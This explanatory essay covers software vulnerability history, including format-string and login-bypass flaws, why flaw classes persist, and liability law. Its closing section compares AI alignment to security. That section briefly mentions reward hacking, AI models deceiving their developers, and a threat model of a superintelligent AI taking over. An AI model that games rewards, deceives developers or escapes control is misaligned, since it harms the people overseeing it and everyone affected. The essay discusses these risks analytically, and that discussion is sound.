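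Google's threat analysts counted 63 zero-days used in real attacks in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. This number might fall if software were getting harder to attack, but it could also rise as defenses improve, because attackers need zero-days more when their victims install patches promptly. Investigators have also become better at noticing zero-days, which would raise the count.

The choice of targets is more informative than the total. In 2024, zero-day attacks on browsers fell by about a third and those on phones by about half. Products for companies, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, accounted for 44 percent of the total. Browser and phone makers had spent heavily on mitigations and automatic updates. We would expect this shift if that work had made their products harder to attack, though one year's figures are weak evidence by themselves.

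### From disclosure to attack, and from patch to repair

Once a flaw is public, users are safer if attackers take longer to exploit it or if owners install the fix sooner. Attackers have become faster. The worms of 2001 to 2003 appeared about one to six months after the flaws they exploited became public. Google's Mandiant division put the average time to exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at 5 days in 2023.

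Attackers can begin exploiting a vulnerability within days of its disclosure. In mid-July 2026, a security company published details of an SQL injection vulnerability in WordPress itself, and attacks had begun by July 20, according to Ullrich (2026) in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*.

Repairs often take much longer, especially when the flaw is in a library that other libraries depend on. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examines Log4Shell, a severe flaw from 2021 in a popular Java logging library. The library's developers released a fix quickly, but it took 308 days for half of the affected libraries in Java's main public collection to stop depending on a vulnerable version. Fifteen months after the announcement, 392 popular projects on GitHub still used a vulnerable version.

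Most of the delay came from indirect dependencies. If an application uses a reporting library that uses the logging library, the application's developers may have to wait until the reporting library adopts the fix. In the Java collection, 99 percent of dependencies specified one preferred version instead of a range, so a fixed version didn't spread automatically.

By this measure, many users are worse off than before. Automatic updates protect browsers and phones much better than they protect business software assembled from other people's libraries.

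### Financial losses

The most direct sign of progress would be a fall in losses relative to the amount of business done online. But the losses the FBI recorded from Internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. More than four-fifths of the 2024 total, though, came from fraud, such as false investment schemes, and criminals don't need a software vulnerability to persuade someone to transfer money.

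Many companies also keep their losses private, and a few large incidents can dominate a year's total. Rising losses therefore show that people are using computers to steal more money, but they are weak evidence of whether the software has become more secure.

### Harder targets, more software

The best explanation of the evidence up to 2025 is that security improved for some products while the amount of software grew faster. Taking over an up-to-date phone or browser required more skill and money than it had twenty years before. Prices, the shift in zero-day targets and the history of mitigations all support this, though each is open to other explanations. No study described here shows a comparable improvement across software in general.

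Growth in the amount of software can cancel out a large improvement in its security. Debian had six times as many packages in 2017 as in 2002. Even if the number of flaws per package had fallen by two-thirds over those years, the whole collection would still have had twice as many flaws. Nobody installs all of Debian, but companies do add products over time. Help Net Security's report advises them to base their security budgets on the number of different products they run, because the number of products adds more work than the number of bugs.

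An attacker can also choose the weakest of those products. Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, so it did not need an expensive browser exploit.

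## How long vulnerability classes take to decline once they are known

Vulnerability totals across all software can hide changes in a single class, because one class may decline while another grows. Four dates help track a class: when someone first described it publicly, when attackers first used it on a large scale, when a remedy that removes it first existed, and when it became rare in practice.

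The date by which a vulnerability class has declined depends on the threshold used. Here, a class has declined if the number of new flaws has fallen by at least four-fifths from its peak and stayed low for several years while people kept looking for them.

A vulnerability class can seem to disappear when researchers lose interest in it. Christey and Martin (2007), in *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, sorted the CVE records of 2001 to 2006 by type. Operating-system command injection, which lets outsiders add commands to an operating-system command line, fell from 3.8 to 0.4 percent of the records. Christey and Martin couldn't tell whether programmers had improved or researchers had stopped looking. The second explanation now seems more likely, since command injection was still in the top ten of MITRE's 2025 list.

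A vulnerability class can also decline in one organisation long before it declines everywhere. A company can change its tools and make all its programmers use them, as Google did, but nobody can do that for all software. Even when a fix is available, it spreads slowly. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* found that, in the Java collection where Log4Shell persisted, only about 9 percent of known vulnerabilities had disappeared from the latest versions of all the libraries that depended on the faulty code.

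### Seven classes and their dates

| Class | First described | First mass exploitation | First remedy that removes it | Decline in one organisation | Decline worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1972 | 1988, Morris worm | Early 1960s, array checks | Android, 2019–2024 | No, after 54 years |
| Use-after-free | 2007 | 2008, Internet Explorer attacks | About 1960, automatic memory management | Android, 2019–2024 | No, after 19 years |
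| SQL injection | 1998 | 2008, automated attacks on websites | Early 1990s, parameterised queries | Google, by 2024 | No, after 28 years |
| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | 2005, MySpace worm | By 2014, Google's safe templates | Google, by 2024 | No, after 26 years |
| Format string | 1999 | 2001, Ramen worm | 2005, dangerous feature off by default (partial) | No separate figures | Yes, by about 2012 |
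| Rowhammer | 2014 | None known | 2024, a counter for every row (optional) | None known | No, after 12 years |
| Spectre | 2018 | None known | None at an acceptable speed | None known | No, after almost 9 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Programmers had known for decades that dangling pointers cause crashes. *Memory Errors*, a history by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, reports that many people thought a crash was the worst they could do until 2007, when researchers used one to run their own code. The early remedies for the first two classes were too slow for most operating systems and browsers, so one could instead count from Rust's first stable release, which would move both dates to 2015. Android's figures cover all memory errors together, so they don't show how much each class fell.

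Reports of memory errors, such as buffer overflows, began to fall in 2007, but van der Veen and colleagues found that the number of published exploits for them kept growing. They suspected that some researchers had begun selling flaws or reporting them privately for a reward. They also counted 104 exploits in kits sold to criminals, 66 of which used memory errors.

Cross-site scripting has declined only slightly as a share of recorded flaws. It accounted for 18.5 percent of CVE records in 2006 and, according to *2024 CVE Data Review and Insights* (2025), 15.6 percent in 2024. The number of cross-site scripting records rose about fivefold over that period because the whole catalogue grew about sixfold.

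Format strings are the only one of the seven classes to have become rare, which took about 13 years. For the other six, the time since the first description is only a minimum. If all six became rare tomorrow, the median for the seven classes would be 19 years, so the true median is at least that long. But these seven are well known partly because most of them have lasted, so a class that vanished quickly could easily be missing from the list.

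### Format strings, the fast case

C programs usually print text with printf() or a related function. Its first argument, the format string, contains ordinary text and directives that begin with a percent sign. The directive `%d`, for example, prints the next argument as a whole number. The function has no way to check how many arguments the caller supplied. If the directives need more arguments than that, it uses whatever data comes next, usually from the stack.

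There are two ways to print a name that a user has typed:

```
printf("%s", name);
printf(name);
```

The first line prints the name as data. The second is shorter and gives the same result for ordinary names, so programmers used it for years. But in the second, printf() reads the name as a format string, so anyone who types percent signs can give instructions to printf().

Most format directives only read memory. The exception is `%n`, which takes an address from the arguments and writes the number of characters printed so far to that address. An attacker who controls the format string can use `%n` to write almost any value almost anywhere in the program's memory. The bug is therefore an injection flaw that leads to a memory error.

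Tymm Twillman found the first known format string vulnerability in September 1999 while checking the code of a file-transfer server, and published it on the Bugtraq mailing list. Few people paid attention until June 23, 2000, when someone posted an exploit for WU-FTPD, another file-transfer server. Tens of thousands of machines were vulnerable at once, according to *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition*. *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, an early guide to the attack, puts the delay between publication and general alarm at one year, compared with roughly a decade for buffer overflows.

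Researchers then found many more format-string flaws, because the mistake is easy to spot in source code. One Bugtraq contributor found several in an evening by searching for calls to a single logging function. In January 2001 the Ramen worm spread between Linux machines through such flaws in three programs. That year Cowan, Barringer and colleagues wrote in *FormatGuard* that format-string flaws had overtaken buffer overflows as the most common kind of flaw for breaking into machines remotely.

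Compilers could help because the unsafe call is visible on a single line. From 2001, GCC could warn about a call like `printf(name)`, which has a variable as its format string and no other arguments. To fix it, the programmer only had to change the call to `printf("%s", name)`.

FormatGuard, a modified C library, protected programs whose developers hadn't made the correction. It counted the arguments in each call and stopped the program if the format string required more. Cowan and colleagues tested it with real exploits against eight vulnerable programs, and it stopped the attacks on six. The other two, including WU-FTPD, didn't use the library's printing functions. FormatGuard also required changes to about 70 of the 500 or so packages in the team's version of Linux, whereas their earlier stack-canary tool had required changes to only two.

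A simpler remedy was to remove `%n`. Cowan and colleagues rejected this because `%n` was in the C standard and some real programs used it. Microsoft turned it off by default in its 2005 compiler. Microsoft's *Whatever Happened to sprintf(..., "%n", ...)* explains that the feature was a security risk and that very few developers used it. A reader replied that about two years earlier he had set one of his machines to crash any program that used `%n`, and had never seen a crash.

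Disabling `%n` broke some programs. The programmer Coldwind found developers complaining that their software no longer worked on Windows Vista, whose standard C library also had it disabled. Microsoft kept the setting, which its documentation page *_set_printf_count_output* still lists as the default.

Other systems took longer. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Support of %n in printf*, a programmer proposed in 2004 that `%n` be removed from the Linux kernel's printing function, but the developers removed it only in 2014. OpenBSD's developers kept it in ordinary programs for years to follow the standard. Version 7.0, released in 2021, was the first to stop programs that used it. The GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, still supports `%n`, but in programs compiled with the library's extra checks, it works only if the format string is in memory that the program can't change. Old programs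 with a fixed format string keep working, but text from an attacker can't use the directive.

Format string vulnerabilities fell from 3.2 percent of CVE records in 2001 to 0.9 percent in 2006. The number of new records did not drop, though, because the catalogue grew at least as fast as their share fell. Van der Veen and colleagues found that by 2012 reports of format string vulnerabilities had fallen almost to zero, while stack and heap errors remained common. Even this fast decline took about 13 years from the first description of the vulnerability class.

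Some format-string flaws still appear. The catalogue page *CWE-134* includes 2024 cases in Fortinet and SonicWall security products, and vuln.today's *CWE-134* lists one from October 2026 in ASUS routers, though an attacker needs an administrator's login to exploit it. Even with `%n` turned off, an attacker can still read memory with the other directives.

### One login bypass in 1994, 2007 and 2026

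Unix systems have a program called login that asks for a password and starts a user's session. On many of them, the option `-f` followed by a user name makes login skip the password. The option is for services that have already checked who the user is.

In May 1994 a Bugtraq reader reported that anyone could use this option from another machine. IBM AIX's remote-login service passed the name a visitor supplied straight to login. UC Davis' *rlogin, login -f option* explains that if the visitor gave the name "-froot", login took it as an option and opened a session for root, the administrator's account. Linux had the same weakness. CERT/CC advised Linux users to install a version of login that accepted the option only if `-f` and the user name arrived as separate arguments. This blocked the attack because the remote-login service always passed the visitor's name as one argument.

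The mistake reappeared in February 2007 in Solaris 10, an operating system from Sun Microsystems. This time the fault was in telnetd, which handles logins over telnet, an old, unencrypted protocol. CERT/CC's *Sun Solaris telnet authentication bypass vulnerability* (2007) explains that telnetd accepted a user name from the visitor's machine and passed it to the login program without checking it properly. In some default configurations, this gave access to other system accounts but not to root.

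*Party like it's 1994* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2007) immediately recognised the Solaris telnet flaw as the old AIX one, but Solaris had not simply inherited it. Sun's *Security Vulnerability in the in.telnetd(1M) Daemon* (2007) states that the two previous versions, Solaris 8 and 9, were safe. Evron's *Solaris telnet vulnberability* (2007) records that when a mailing list participant suggested the flaw was ten years old, the Sun engineer Casper Dik replied that Solaris had gained the `-f` option much later than AIX and Linux. Sun published a workaround on February 12 and a patch the next day, but at least one worm was using the flaw by the end of the month.

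In January 2026 a researcher found the same flaw in the telnetd of GNU InetUtils, a free collection of network programs. *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (Josefsson, 2026) traces it to a change made in March 2015, eight years after the Solaris worm. Anyone who sent "-f root" as the user name gained administrator access. The developers had a patch within a day of the report, and CISA had recorded active attacks by January 27 (GCVE, *CVE-2026-24061*, 2026).

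CERT/CC's 1994 advice would not have stopped this attack. GNU telnetd put the visitor's name into a line of text and then split the line into arguments. Ducklin (2026) pointed out in a reply to the advisory that a name containing a space therefore reached login as two arguments, the form CERT/CC had considered safe. The 1994 remedy depended on how one service called login, and the programmers of another service didn't follow the same rule.

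In *Reminds me of the Solaris telnet 0-day from 2007*, LWN reader dcantrell (2026) regretted that the Solaris case had not prompted other projects to check their own telnet code. Another reader replied that a check in 2007 would have found nothing in InetUtils, because the faulty change was made eight years later. A third criticised the new patch for blocking a list of dangerous characters instead of having telnetd pass login a proper list of arguments. With such a list, the username would always be a single argument, much as a placeholder keeps a value separate from an SQL command. Telnetd would still have to make sure that login didn't treat a name beginning with a hyphen as an option.

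### Why format strings faded and the login bypass returned

Most C programs get printf() from one of a few libraries, so a change there protects programs even if their authors have never heard of format strings. The login bypass had no similar shared code to fix, because each remote-login service built its own call to login. A correct repair in Solaris didn't help the programmers who changed InetUtils in 2015. The WU-FTPD exception supports this explanation, because FormatGuard couldn't protect a program that had its own version of printf().

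A vulnerability class can persist even when there are only a few suppliers, though. Three companies make nearly all DRAM and a handful design most processors, yet Rowhammer and Spectre remain. Counting every row activation slows memory, and stopping speculation would slow processors far more, whereas turning off `%n` has no noticeable effect on speed.

An unsafe feature is also harder to remove when many existing programs depend on it. The C committee kept the function gets() until 2011 because so many programs called it. By contrast, few programs needed `%n`, a feature of printf() in the same libraries, and those that did could usually change a line or turn it back on. A database company that refused queries assembled from pieces of text would break a large share of its customers' websites.

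The people who can make the change also need a reason to accept the disruption it causes. In 2006 one of the fastest-growing flaws on the web was PHP remote file inclusion, which lets an attacker make a site load and run a program from another server. It rose from 2.1 to 13.1 percent of CVE records in a year. Hosting companies could have blocked many of these attacks by turning off a risky PHP feature, but Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones* reports that many left it on. Turning it off would have broken some customers' sites and brought complaints to the hosting company, while the customers bore the risk of leaving it on. Microsoft received complaints about `%n` too, but after the Code Red, Slammer and Blaster worms it also had a strong reason to make Windows harder to attack.

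## Why the flaws last: intrinsic difficulty, adversaries, or old code and incentives

Format string vulnerabilities became less common because a few library makers could switch off a feature that hardly anyone used. That history suggests a vulnerability class lasts when removing it costs too much, or when the people who could remove it have little reason to. Some researchers are more pessimistic and think nobody could find every flaw in a large program, even with unlimited money. Others stress that an attacker needs only one flaw and will keep looking until they find one. These explanations lead to different predictions about when flaws should become rare.

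### What Rice's theorem rules out

The pessimistic case starts from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

"Writes past the end of a buffer" is one such property of C programs. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program has it. Someone could then take any program that never overflows a buffer and add a final line that overflows one. The combined program overflows only if the original reaches its end, so the tool could be used to determine whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs, so no such tool can exist.

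The theorem applies only to tools that must handle every program and never give a wrong answer. People can still prove that one particular program is safe, as Klein's team did for seL4, and a tool can handle every program if some wrong answers are allowed. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects any program it can't show to be safe, including some that would have run without trouble.

Changing the language avoids the problem. If a language checks every array access and allows no exceptions, no program in it can write outside a buffer, so nobody needs a tool to check whether a particular program does.

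Spring's *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that the theory still matters in practice and that every useful program has undiscovered vulnerabilities. Turing and Rice assumed computers with unlimited memory, but Spring argues that a network connection gives a real program an effectively endless supply of input. Even without a network, the number of possible states for a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 8.4 billion digits, far too many states for anyone to check.

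That number is a poor guide to how many flaws there are, because a proof doesn't check the states one at a time. The proof about the 16-byte buffer takes a few sentences and covers names of every length. Spring accepts that proofs can rule out particular kinds of flaw, and that programmers can prove more about code written in deliberately limited languages. Engineers used such languages in a US military research project whose results went into a working prototype of a Boeing helicopter.

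The argument also doesn't show that every program has another vulnerability, even if no general method can list them all. Rice's theorem applies to the short program that copies a name as much as to any other, yet that program has no overflow left to find. Spring's practical advice, to distribute patches quickly and build systems that can withstand a break-in, is sensible even if the stronger claim is wrong.

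### A program with infinitely many flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, offer a proof that the supply of vulnerabilities is infinite. They wrote a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, with 11 deliberate flaws of different kinds. Each time someone runs it, it writes and compiles a new library with five more, including a buffer overflow and a command injection. After *k* runs, the number of flaws is

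11 + 5k

or 5,011 after a thousand runs. The total eventually passes any limit.

They anticipate the objection that these are the same few mistakes repeated. They reply that each repetition is in a different library and needs its own fix, so the CVE rules would give it its own number. They also anticipate the objection that they planted the flaws on purpose, and answer that a flaw's origin doesn't affect the count.

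The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how common flaws are in the software people use. A program that generates a correct library on each run could equally prove that there are infinitely many flawless libraries.

The infinite supply of flaws also comes from a single template, so if a programmer corrects the five faulty passages in it, later runs add no more. Engineers do much the same when they eliminate a class of vulnerability by changing a shared library or a compiler. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos themselves say that it may be possible to find and fix every vulnerability in a particular well-made program.

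### Rules that nobody wrote down

Incomplete specifications are a better argument for intrinsic difficulty. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) argues that engineers should assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, partly because some behaviour looks dangerous only in hindsight.

One of his examples is Markup, an image editor that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023 researchers found that when users cropped a picture, the saved file could still contain the part they had cut off. Someone who shared a cropped photo of a credit card might have shared the whole number. A specification that described only how the cropped picture should look would have allowed this flaw.

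Proofs can also depend on assumptions that fail. Böhme describes two designs for isolating sensitive programs on small processors, both of which researchers had proved secure. Another team identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to attack the designs through each one. Böhme recommends that engineers attack verified software, add whatever the attack reveals to the specification, and prove the software correct again. Each round closes a gap, but engineers can't be sure that no others remain.

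Spring's argument implies that no vulnerability class will come close to zero in large programs, while the argument from specifications allows some classes to disappear. Engineers can state the rule "never write outside a buffer" once and enforce it everywhere, so buffer overflows could become rare while flaws that break unwritten rules continue.

### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

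Ordinary users mostly run into the bugs that appear often, while an attacker can search for rare ones. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used an invented example to show how much this helps the attacker. (He was a computer scientist at Cambridge, not the author of the 1972 Air Force report.)

Suppose a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and testers need a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has a large staff and outside help, worth 10 million hours a year. In the first year they can expect to find

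attacker: 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug

defender: 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 bugs

The defender finds 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker, but only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender hasn't found the attacker's bug.

The paper gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance, both ten times too high for these inputs. Correcting the error strengthens the argument. The chance that the defender has found a particular bug after *T* hours of testing, if it takes *M* hours on average, is

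1 − e^(−T/M)

In the paper, the defender finds the attacker's bug after ten years. With the corrected figures, the defender has slightly under a 10 percent chance of finding it in that time, and would need 69 years to have a 50 percent chance.

Ross Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender needs. But if half of the security bugs are stack overflows, a new compiler might remove them all at once. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though he doubted that vendors would do so soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

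Faster tools can also change the outcome. The table assumes that they multiply both sides' testing by the same factor.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Chance that the defender misses each | Bugs only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | About 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

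The attacker gains from a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up. With a thousandfold speed-up, the defender finds almost everything, and the attacker has less than before. The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that developers fix them immediately. Real flaws vary greatly in how hard they are to find, and Linux's developers could not fix flaws as fast as OpenAI found them. Still, the example shows that the attacker's advantage depends on how much of the software the defender can search.

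Böhme notes that attackers also adapt, moving to the next easiest class of vulnerability when defenders mitigate a popular one. Microsoft's figures are consistent with this, since stack corruption became rarer while uses of freed memory multiplied. Attackers can be selective. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, less than 1 percent of all published CVEs.

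The presence of adversaries explains why a product with few remaining flaws can still be easy to break into, and why mitigations lose some of their value over time. It doesn't explain where the flaws come from, since programmers would forget length checks even if nobody attacked their programs. Format-string flaws also became less common even though attackers had good reason to keep exploiting them.

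### Buyers who can't judge and sellers who don't pay

In his paper, Ross Anderson argues mainly that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. He draws part of his argument from the economist George Akerlof, who explained in 1970 how bad products can drive out good ones.

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

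A software company that designs carefully has higher costs than a careless competitor, but customers see much the same list of features from both. Unlike a used-car seller, a software company may not know how many flaws its product has. It does know whether its programmers use parameterised queries or a memory-safe language, and customers seldom find that out.

Independent testing could help customers choose, but testers have incentives too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays the laboratory and can look for the least demanding one. Under the Pentagon's earlier scheme, the government evaluated the products it planned to rely on.

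Vendors also gain from reaching the market early. A popular program attracts developers who write add-ons for it, which makes it even more popular, and customers then find it expensive to switch. Ross Anderson therefore considered it rational in many markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Speed matters to customers even after release. Böhme cites a finding by Microsoft's browser security team that turning off just-in-time compilation, which makes scripts run faster, could block about half of the Chrome exploits seen in real attacks. Browser makers leave just-in-time compilation on by default.

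Companies also take less care when someone else bears the loss. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is unusually direct evidence that liability affects security. Anderson and Moore later wrote in their survey *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives were becoming as important to dependable systems as technical design.

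Incentives explain less about flaws in free software, whose developers often have no customers to mislead. Old code is a larger part of the problem there. Billions of lines of C and C++ are in use, other programs depend on how that code behaves, and a rewrite can introduce new mistakes. Daniel Stenberg, the main developer of the file-transfer tool curl, doesn't believe in rewriting programs in any language. Böhme quotes him as preferring to replace components gradually, so that curl might be mostly Rust in 10 or 20 years, or might never be.

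If the flaws last mainly because of old code and incentives, a class of vulnerability should decline wherever someone has both a reason to remove it and control over the code that programmers share.

### Liability and the Cyber Resilience Act

Economists' usual remedy is to make the party that can prevent the harm pay for it. In 2000 Hal Varian applied this to attacks in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic. He argued that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking someone else. He proposed making the networks that the traffic came from pay for the attacks, because they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

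Governments later moved toward holding software makers liable. In 2023 the White House proposed working with Congress on a liability law for insecure products. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. This kind of liability works only if an injured person can show that a particular flaw caused the harm, which is difficult when an attacker leaves few traces.

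The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead sets rules that manufacturers must meet before they sell a product with digital components. Its preamble cites two problems: products have many vulnerabilities and inconsistent updates, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. The second is essentially Akerlof's explanation.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported three days after the requirement took effect that the EU's system for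 receiving these reports was running. The Act won't apply in full until December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

From then on, manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the Act's first annex, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. That gives them a reason to fix reported flaws, but less reason to eliminate a whole class of flaws, since a C program full of undiscovered overflows could meet this requirement. The Act's requirements are deliberately neutral about technology, so manufacturers don't have to use a memory-safe language.

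The Act also leaves out a good deal of software. It doesn't cover websites that aren't part of a product's functions, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary online shop with an SQL injection flaw. Developers who give their software away without making money from it are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. A manufacturer that builds free code into its product is still responsible for the product, so it has a reason to help fix that code.

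### Which explanation fits which class

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Finding every flaw is impossible | No class comes close to zero in large programs |
| Specifications are incomplete | Classes with a simple rule can disappear, but flaws outside the written rules continue |
| Attackers search and adapt | When defenders close off one class, attackers turn to another |
| Old code and poor incentives | A class declines where someone has the power and a reason to change shared code |

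Evidence about software as a whole doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, and individual cases are more useful. Gueye and Mell took the nearly constant mix of flaws from 2005 to 2019 as a sign that the industry had done poorly at correcting the most common ones. But the mix could also have stayed the same because the flaws were impossible to remove.

Memory errors best fit the explanation that flaws last because of old code and incentives. Android had far fewer of them after its developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages, although most of the old C and C++ remained. Other vulnerabilities rose, as they might if attackers and researchers had turned to them instead, but the total across both kinds still fell from about 290 in 2019 to about 150 in 2024. For much of the earlier period, the obstacle was partly technical, because developers had no memory-safe language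 fast enough for an operating system. The case for old code and incentives would be weaker if Rust and C++ components of the same age and purpose had similar numbers of memory errors.

Injection flaws are an even clearer case, since a remedy existed before anyone had published the attack. They almost vanished from Google's new code once its libraries rejected unsafe text, while other companies kept reporting thousands. Google could change the code its programmers shared, and it bore the consequences of its own mistakes. If other companies adopted similar libraries and still found as many injection flaws as before, the cause would have to be something more basic than defaults and incentives.

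Hardware flaws have mixed causes. Spectre fits the argument from specifications, because processors leaked secrets through effects that their manuals did not describe. But both Spectre and Rowhammer have lasted largely because the remedies slow computers too much. Chip makers could test the argument from specifications by guaranteeing exactly which traces a program can leave. If researchers kept finding leaks at the same rate, a complete specification would look intrinsically hard to write, whereas an end to the leaks would make the earlier omissions look more like a business decision.

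Logic bugs are the best evidence for intrinsic difficulty. Rust's compiler is written mostly in safe Rust, yet it accepted programs that broke the language's central guarantee. The login bypass and Markup's cropped pictures involved no memory errors either. No single rule covers all three, so no single change to a language or library would have prevented them all. This conclusion would be wrong if a company cut its logic bugs as sharply as Google cut cross-site scripting, for example by having AI models write and check specifications for all its software.

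From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will test how much incentives matter. If they matter as much as Ross Anderson thought, manufacturers should reduce flaws in the products the Act covers faster than companies reduce them on websites outside its scope. A fair comparison will require similar effort to find flaws in both groups, because the Act's reporting rules alone will reveal more flaws in the covered products.

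## What software security suggests about aligning AI under adversarial pressure

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. Paul Christiano's *AI alignment topics* defines alignment more broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Under either definition, misalignment resembles a logic bug, because a misaligned system usually breaks rules that nobody has fully written down.

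Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Developers can test the finished model, but they can't yet read its weights well enough to predict what it will do with every input. Some researchers therefore look for lessons in software security, where people have long dealt with systems that pass their tests but fail when someone tries to break them.

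### The argument from security

Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, compared AI alignment with security in a 2016 essay. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes his claim that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and the reverse. His first reason was that an AI system used in the real world has to keep working when people attack its code, its hardware or the rewards it is trained on. His second was that if a serious failure could one day arise by itself, an attacker will probably cause it on purpose first, which would give alignment researchers early examples to study.

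Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more pessimistic argument in two fictional dialogues. In the first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert explains to a philanthropist why secure software is so hard to build. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compared AI alignment to software security again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

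The argument rests on three premises: a strong search finds rare failures, fixing flaws one by one doesn't guarantee that none remain, and some failures leave no chance to try again.

In the first dialogue, a program accepts thousand-byte inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible ones. A machine that had tried a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ chance of finding a bad one, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky's expert adds that the attacker's intentions matter less than the search. Any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered.

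Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a longer version of the comparison, expresses the difference in terms of logic:

ordinary engineering: there is a design *d* that works

security: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *d* withstands *a*

An engineer can show that a bridge design works by building a bridge that stands up, but a security engineer whose design has survived a hundred attacks still doesn't know whether it will survive the next one.

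The second premise is that defences added one at a time can share a flaw that defeats them all. Suppose a company encrypts its password file and hides the key, then encrypts that key and hides the new one, and so on until it has seven keys. If each barrier had a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, an attacker would get through all seven once in 10 million attempts. But the failures aren't independent, because a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes every key. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1 percent, however many keys the company hides.

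Yudkowsky's expert would store only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can practically reverse, so the system stays fairly safe even if someone reads the password file. The system still depends on other assumptions, such as passwords being hard to guess. The Morris worm guessed many passwords that Unix had stored in scrambled form. Extra complexity can also help an attacker. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma cipher machine. Engineers added a reflector that passed each letter through the wheels a second time, but this meant that no letter was ever encoded as itself, which helped codebreakers.

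*IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the debate about the 2025 book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares take the third premise from space probes, which engineers usually can't repair after launch, rather than from software. They argue that researchers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to be dangerous, and that a failure in the first system strong enough to take over would be final.

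Security engineers normally get more than one attempt. Lecture notes for an MIT computer security course tell students that they can't get the goals, the assumptions about attackers or the code right the first time, and must learn from attacks. Google developed its safe libraries and Chrome's pointer protections after years of failures it could study. If AI developers couldn't learn from failures and try again, their position would be worse than anything in the history of software vulnerabilities. That history gives little evidence about whether they can, because people were able to repair the damage even after Heartbleed and Slammer.

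Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking (a model cheating to get a high score) in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous. He gives a better than even chance that they can also study models that deceive their developers, if such models emerge. Researchers have since found and measured reward hacking in many models. The main dispute is still whether a remedy that works on those models will also work on much stronger ones.

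### Objections to the comparison

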